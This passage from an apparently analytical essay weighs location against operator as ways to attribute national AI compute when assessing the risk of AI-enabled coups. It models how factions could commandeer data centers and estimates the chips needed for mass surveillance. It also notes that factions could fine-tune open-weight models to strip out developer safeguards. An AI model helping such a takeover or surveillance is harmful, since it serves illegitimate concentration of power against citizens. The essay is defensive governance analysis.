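How likely an operator is to comply also depends on the request. Telenor carried out the Myanmar army's blocking orders but balked at helping it intercept communications. A cloud company might suspend an opposition group's account to protect its staff but refuse to run a surveillance program. Its home government could also punish it for helping a junta. An analyst should therefore use at least two values of q, with the higher one for requests to stop serving somebody. As long as companies treat the two kinds of request differently, attribution by operator remains the better guide to whether a faction could use the compute.

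A second objection is that repression may need very little compute. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. Suppose a country has 10 million people, about as many as the UAE, and each writes 10,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, so this is about 7,500 words. The faction wants an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to read all of it. Such a model needs about 140 billion operations per token, so an H100 working at the speed Davidson and colleagues assume could read about 5,700 tokens a second:

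10 million × 10,000 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 5,700 tokens per second ≈ 200 H100s

That is less than half a percent of the locally run site. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, one telecoms company or a well-equipped university might have enough chips. Amodei thinks data centers in countries with weaker institutions don't pose much risk unless they are very large. That may be right for advanced military uses, but seems too optimistic about surveillance.

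This objection is largely right. For surveillance, a country's total compute matters less than whether any local operator has a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and many countries will have such an operator. It is harder to get the messages, since many people use encrypted apps, and to find police who will act on the results. Total compute matters more if the faction wants to replace much of the civil service with AI or run slower, more capable models on every case.

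The third objection is that a faction can rent compute abroad without seizing anything. Chinese developers have rented compute in Malaysia, and a ruling circle could do the same through a front company. Using a model over the internet would be simpler still. Any count of chips on the country's territory, or of chips its companies own or operate, would miss this capacity.

Rented access is useful for preparing a coup but risky to depend on afterwards. The provider can close the account once it learns who the customer is, and sanctions may force it to. The model may also refuse to help. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who want to shift power, notes that developers' policies prohibit helping with the illegitimate concentration of power. But these safeguards may be uneven. *PowerBench* cites a study in which eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became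 more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin.

A faction with its own copy of the weights has more freedom because it can retrain the model. Davidson and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its developer's rules. A careful faction might therefore rent the best models while preparing, then switch to open-weight models on local machines before anyone could cut off its access. The number of locally operated chips is again the relevant figure for that second stage.

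### A faction in the operator's home country

The same reasoning applies in reverse if the faction seizes power where the operator has its headquarters. It can't send soldiers to a site abroad, but it can give orders to people who can log in to that site. If h is the chance that the head office obeys and d is the chance that the host country disconnects the site in time, the capacity the faction can use there is:

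c × h × (1 − d)

Suppose, again with invented values, that the head office has a 50% chance of obeying a faction in its home country and the host has a 30% chance of cutting the connection. That faction could expect to use about 88,600 of the 253,000 H100e at the foreign-run site, more than twice as much as a faction in the host country. It could expect to deny others about 126,500, compared with 227,700 for the host-country faction. If the chance of disconnection stays at 30%, the home-country faction can expect to use more of the site's capacity than the host-country faction whenever the head office is at least 23% likely to obey.

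This case matters most for the United States, whose companies operate about half, by investment, of the foreign data centers that Richardson and colleagues recorded. If counting by operator adds 10 percentage points to the American share of the world's AI compute, as a rough estimate suggests, American companies were running about 2 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, about eight times the capacity of the foreign-run site in the model. Counting by location would credit all of that compute to other countries.

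A faction in Washington would also have the much larger American capacity at home, so the choice of attribution rule makes a smaller relative difference for it than for most others. Which companies and executives obeyed the faction would matter more. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI industries as a greater danger than non-democratic countries that merely host large data centers, partly because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards.

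In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that a successful coup in the country leading AI development could let its leaders effectively take control of the rest of the world. They would need a very large lead in AI, and host countries could resist by shutting down the sites on their territory. But host countries might have little warning, because an administrator reassigning chips for a faction looks much like one doing routine work.

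A host country can protect itself by insisting that a local company hold the credentials, but this also makes it easier for a domestic faction to commandeer the chips. If the foreign-run site had the same q, u and s as the locally run one, a host-country faction could expect to use about 209,900 H100e there, up from 39,600. The host country could instead require administrators in both countries to approve any large reassignment of chips. Neither country's faction could then easily use the machines alone, although each could block the other's work.

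## How should a dataset record who holds a country's compute?

A dataset should record each party to a data center separately, with that party's country, and let users choose which entries to add up. Statisticians already do something similar for banks and ships, which also have owners in one country and operations in another.

### Banks by office and by headquarters

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes statistics that classify banks' foreign lending by the country of the office that made the loan and, separately, by the country of the bank's headquarters. McGuire, von Peter and Zhu (2024), in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*, call these the residence view and the nationality view.

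The United Kingdom's international banking looks much bigger by residence than by nationality. In March 2016, banks located there reported $4.5 trillion of cross-border lending, more than banks in any other country, according to BIS's *The United Kingdom as a hub for international banking* (2016). Foreign banks' British offices did a large share of this lending, and banks headquartered in the UK did notably less cross-border business worldwide. At the end of 2025, banks in the UK had $6.4 trillion of claims on other countries (Bank of England's *External business of Monetary Financial Institutions operating in the UK* (2026)), while British-owned banks had $5.2 trillion worldwide (Bank of England's *Consolidated worldwide claims*). These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second includes foreign branches' local loans and excludes lending within a banking group. In Luxembourg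 and the Cayman Islands, where nearly all the banks are foreign, counting by nationality removes most of the total. For Switzerland, the nationality figure is larger.

The choice of rule can also change whether a lender or supplier looks foreign. More than 40% of cross-border bank credit to mainland China comes from Chinese banks' offices in financial centers outside the mainland, mainly Hong Kong, according to *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2026). Under a residence rule, this credit looks foreign. The same rule would make a Chinese developer that rents chips from a Chinese cloud company in Singapore seem to depend on a foreign supplier.

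Recording nationality can also reveal a common cause behind changes in many countries. Cross-border lending shrank after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and McGuire and colleagues show that European banks cutting back abroad accounted for most of the decline, which some observers saw as a general retreat from globalisation. If American hyperscalers stopped building overseas, a count by location would show a slowdown in many countries at once, and only a count by operator would show that the same few companies had caused it.

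Whether to use residence or nationality depends on the question. BIS's *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* (2024) recommends residence for studying where money comes from and where it goes, and nationality for studying which banking systems would suffer if borrowers in a country could not repay.

The BIS can publish both sets of figures because banks have to report them. In the 1970s, banks moved business to Caribbean and other offshore centers, where the statistics didn't cover it, so central banks told them to combine their offshore offices' figures with those of the head office. The BIS began collecting these consolidated figures in 1983. Investment funds have no such system, so researchers still have to piece together who controls what from many sources. The same is true of AI compute, although its operators know who owns the chips and who logs in.

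### Ships by flag and by owner

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, counts merchant ships both by country of registration and by the owners' country. In 2026 Liberia had the largest register, with ships able to carry 447 million tons, and Greece had the largest fleet by ownership, at 397 million tons (UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026)). In 2024 ships under the Greek flag could carry 56 million tons, while Greek-owned ships could carry 395 million (UNCTAD's *Maritime profile* of Greece). Only 562 of 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025 (ot.gr's *Greece Remains World's Maritime Powerhouse in 2025* (2025)).

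A ship's flag is more like a company's place of registration than a data center's location. A Liberian-flagged ship may never visit Liberia, so Liberia's police may never be able to reach it, but a host country's police can always reach a data center.

UNCTAD's ownership figures leave out ships under 1,000 gross tons, because their true owners are not always known. That excludes nearly half of the world's 116,000 ships but very little of their capacity. A compute dataset with a similar cutoff would still give good national totals, but it would be a poor guide to surveillance, since a few hundred chips may be enough for a faction to read a small country's messages.

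### The Effective US Control fleet

American military planners went further and treated ownership as a sign that they could use a ship. Since around the Second World War, they have counted certain foreign-flagged ships with American owners as available in an emergency. *Increasing the Size of the Effective United States Control Fleet* (Marcus, Torok and colleagues, 2002) describes this fleet as majority American-owned ships registered in Liberia, Panama, Honduras, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands. Planners would turn to it after using up American-flagged ships.

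The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours cast doubt on the idea. Liberia, which had the largest of these registers, barred ships under its flag from carrying arms to the Middle East. To obey Washington, an American owner would have had to defy Liberia. The United States did not requisition the fleet, so nobody found out whether the owners would have defied Liberia or whether their mostly foreign crews would have sailed. Some crews on chartered foreign ships had earlier refused to take military cargo to Vietnam. American ownership proved unreliable on land too. During the same war, the oil company Aramco, still mostly American-owned, followed Saudi orders to cut off supplies to the US military.

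The count was also wrong. Marcus and colleagues found that the Defense Department was relying on 57 militarily useful tankers from the fleet, when they expected only 25 to be available in 2005. The government's database was out of date, and the whole fleet had lost 38% of its ships between 1986 and 2000, mainly because changes in American tax law had made owning them less attractive. The count also depended on the definition of "militarily useful", which covered only tankers under 100,000 tons that could sail faster than 12 knots. Accepting tankers of any size would have raised the 2006 figure from 25 to 62. Planners had not kept in touch with the owners either, and the committee meant to arrange the use of tankers had not met for six years.

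The same caution applies to the roughly 2 million H100e that American companies may run abroad. The host country's position is like that of a ship's flag state, and the local technicians' position is like that of the crew. A data center can't be moved to a friendly port, but its operator can direct it from its home country, which a shipowner in 1973 could not do. A dataset should therefore record as fact who owns and runs the machines, and leave whether those parties would cooperate to a separate estimate.

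### How rules decide a company's nationality

The simplest rule assigns a company's compute to the country where the company has its headquarters. Another rule uses the country of the ultimate parent, which is the company at the top of the ownership chain that no other company controls. This rule is harder to evade with a local subsidiary, but it needs a definition of control, which many rules base on the percentage of shares owned.

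The 50% test in American sanctions, which Rosneft's stake in Nayara fell just short of, applies at each link in the ownership chain. If a sanctioned firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, C is covered even though the sanctioned firm's economic interest in C is only a quarter. The port fees that the United States announced in April 2025 had a stricter ownership test. Operators of Chinese-built ships could avoid the fee if the ship's owner was under American control and at least 75% American-owned, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). A shipowner that is 60% American-owned would pass the majority test for the Effective US Control fleet but fail the 75% test for port fees.

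Any ownership threshold can also misidentify who controls a company. Wingtech owns all of Nexperia but cannot direct its Dutch headquarters, while a founder with a small stake can control a company through special voting shares. A dataset should record ownership percentages and any special voting rights, so that users can apply whichever threshold they need.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is the most detailed attempt so far to attribute AI chips by two rules at once. Its treatment of a shipment depended on both the chips' destination and the nationality of the company sending them, as Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

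The framework put countries into three tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies, the third of China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the second of almost everyone else. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* sets out the limits, which would have treated a 100,000-H100e data center in the UAE, a second-tier country, very differently depending on its owner:

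| Owner | Treatment under the framework |
|---|---|
| American company with a "universal" authorisation | Allowed, if the company kept within limits on its worldwide distribution of compute |
| Emirati company with a "national" authorisation | Allowed, within a limit of about 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026 |
| Emirati company without one | Too large for the UAE's general allocation of 49,901 H100e through 2027 |
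| Chinese company | Presumption of denial |

An American company with the universal authorisation had to keep at least 50% of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in first-tier countries, with no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A company with 2 million H100e could therefore have put up to 500,000 in the second tier, but only 140,000 in the UAE. To own all 253,000 H100e planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, it would have needed at least 3.6 million worldwide:

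253,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 3.6 million

CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7% limit. According to Heim, the Emirati company G42 would have needed a new authorisation for each country where it wanted to build, while Microsoft would have needed only one for all of them.

The framework sensibly tested both location and headquarters, because chips might leave the site and the wrong company might control them. But these tests did not show who could log in, so the framework also set conditions on vetting staff, reporting installations and protecting model weights. A dataset that recorded only location and headquarters would give the same entry to an American-owned site with local administrators and to one that only people in Seattle could operate.

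### A record for one facility

The record below, for Google's planned hub in Visakhapatnam, covers more than the framework's two tests. The buildings will presumably belong to AdaniConneX, which is half owned by an Indian ultimate parent and half by a Swedish one.

| Field | Entry | Country of ultimate parent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | India (state of Andhra Pradesh) | n/a | High |
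| Building owner | AdaniConneX: 50% Adani, 50% EdgeConneX | India 50%, Sweden 50% | Medium |
| Chip owner | Google, presumed | United States | Medium |
| Operator | Google, presumed | United States | Medium |
| User | Google and its customers | United States; customers unknown | Medium |
| Where credentials are held | Undisclosed | Unknown | None |
| Working capacity | 0 H100e | n/a | High |
| Planned capacity | About 1.24 million H100e, first phase in August 2028 | n/a | Low |
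| Date of this record | December 5, 2026 | n/a | n/a |

"High" means that an official document or direct observation supports the entry. "Medium" means that the entry follows from partial evidence or the company's normal practice, and "low" means that it is based on a rough calculation. Each entry should also link to its source, as Richardson and colleagues did by saving web addresses for the 26 variables they recorded on each project.

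Equal stakes cause trouble for any rule with a 50% threshold. If an analyst attributed the planned capacity by who owns the buildings, the result would depend on how the rule treated a tie:

| Rule | India (H100e) | Sweden (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Split by stake | 620,000 | 620,000 |
| Every owner with at least 50% | 1,240,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Only an owner with more than 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second rule counts the site twice, and the third omits it. Splitting by stake is best for world totals because the shares add up to the whole. But it misrepresents control, since neither partner can run half the site alone. To show control, the record should include who appoints the managers and which decisions need both partners' consent.

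The credentials field would be the most useful for judging a takeover, but it is the hardest to fill. Researchers could start with questions that companies might answer, such as whether anyone in the host country can reassign machines acting alone, and whether the site would keep working if its links abroad failed. A faction could use a public list of administrators to decide whom to detain, so the public version should record only whether the credentials are in the host country, abroad or split between them. An auditor could check the details in confidence.

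### Unknown operators, unbuilt sites and changes of hands

If nobody can identify a site's operator, the dataset should record the operator as "unknown". Assuming that the operator is local would exaggerate the host country's control, and dropping the site would favour the large foreign companies that the press names most often. The dataset should also distinguish between an operator that researchers looked for and did not find, one that the parties refused to name, and one that nobody has looked for. Richardson and colleagues warn that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, particularly supercomputers, so these gaps are not random. National totals should therefore be given as a range, with the unknown sites counted first as foreign-run and then as locally run.

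A dataset should list planned capacity and working capacity in separate columns, as UNCTAD does with ships on order and the existing fleet. In May 2025, ships able to run on alternative fuels made up 53% of the tonnage on order but 8% of the tonnage at sea. A single figure for India that combined working chips with the Visakhapatnam plan would consist mostly of capacity not due until 2028 or later. Each planned site should have an expected opening date and the date when somebody last checked progress. Its chips should move to the working column only once there is evidence that they are running.

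When a site changes owner, the dataset should add a new entry with a start date and keep the old one. Under BIS guidance, reporting authorities should treat a bank's change of nationality as a break in the series and give figures for both before and after it. If G42 legally became an American company in 2027, a dataset following this practice would shift its compute from the Emirati ownership total to the American one and note that no chips had moved.

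The dates of legal and practical changes can be far apart. A good record of Telenor's network in Myanmar would show the army's first orders in February 2021 and the approved sale in March 2022 as separate events. Owners may also change registration to avoid penalties. The average time between sanctions on a ship and its move to a new flag halved in 2025, according to UNCTAD text in Marina Civil's *The top registries and ship owning nations of the world*. An annual survey of data centers could miss a quick transfer between shell companies.

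### Testing a coup-risk model

A model of coup risk might include how much compute a faction could use. Modellers can't learn from past coups which measure predicts best, because no faction is known to have seized a large AI cluster. They can still test whether their conclusions depend on the measure by running the model once with each one and keeping everything else the same.

The three countries below are invented, and their usable capacity is calculated with the earlier model of a takeover. Under that model's invented values, a faction can expect to use about 16% of the capacity at a foreign-run site and 83% at a locally run one.

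| Country | By location (H100e) | By operator (H100e) | Usable in the model (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all foreign-run | 300,000 | 0 | 47,000 |
| B: all locally run | 100,000 | 100,000 | 83,000 |
| C: operator unknown | 80,000 | 0 to 80,000 | 12,500 to 66,400 |

A looks the most exposed by location, but B does by operator or by usable capacity, whoever runs the site in C. The modeller should therefore say that any finding that B is at greater risk than A depends on the attribution rule. The order of A and C depends on who runs the site in C, which is unknown. C passes A in usable capacity if the chance that its operator is local exceeds about 64%, so identifying that operator would do more to settle the ranking than a better chip count in any of the three countries.

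The modeller also has to avoid discounting foreign operators twice. Capacity by operator already leaves out foreign-run sites, so reducing it again because foreign companies are less likely to comply will understate the risk. It is safer to start from capacity by location and apply the chances of compliance and seizure to each site.

The modeller can also test the model by entering a purely legal change of ownership, such as a new Delaware parent for G42, while keeping the staff, guards and credentials the same. If the predicted risk of a takeover in the UAE drops sharply, the prediction depends on legal ownership rather than operational control.
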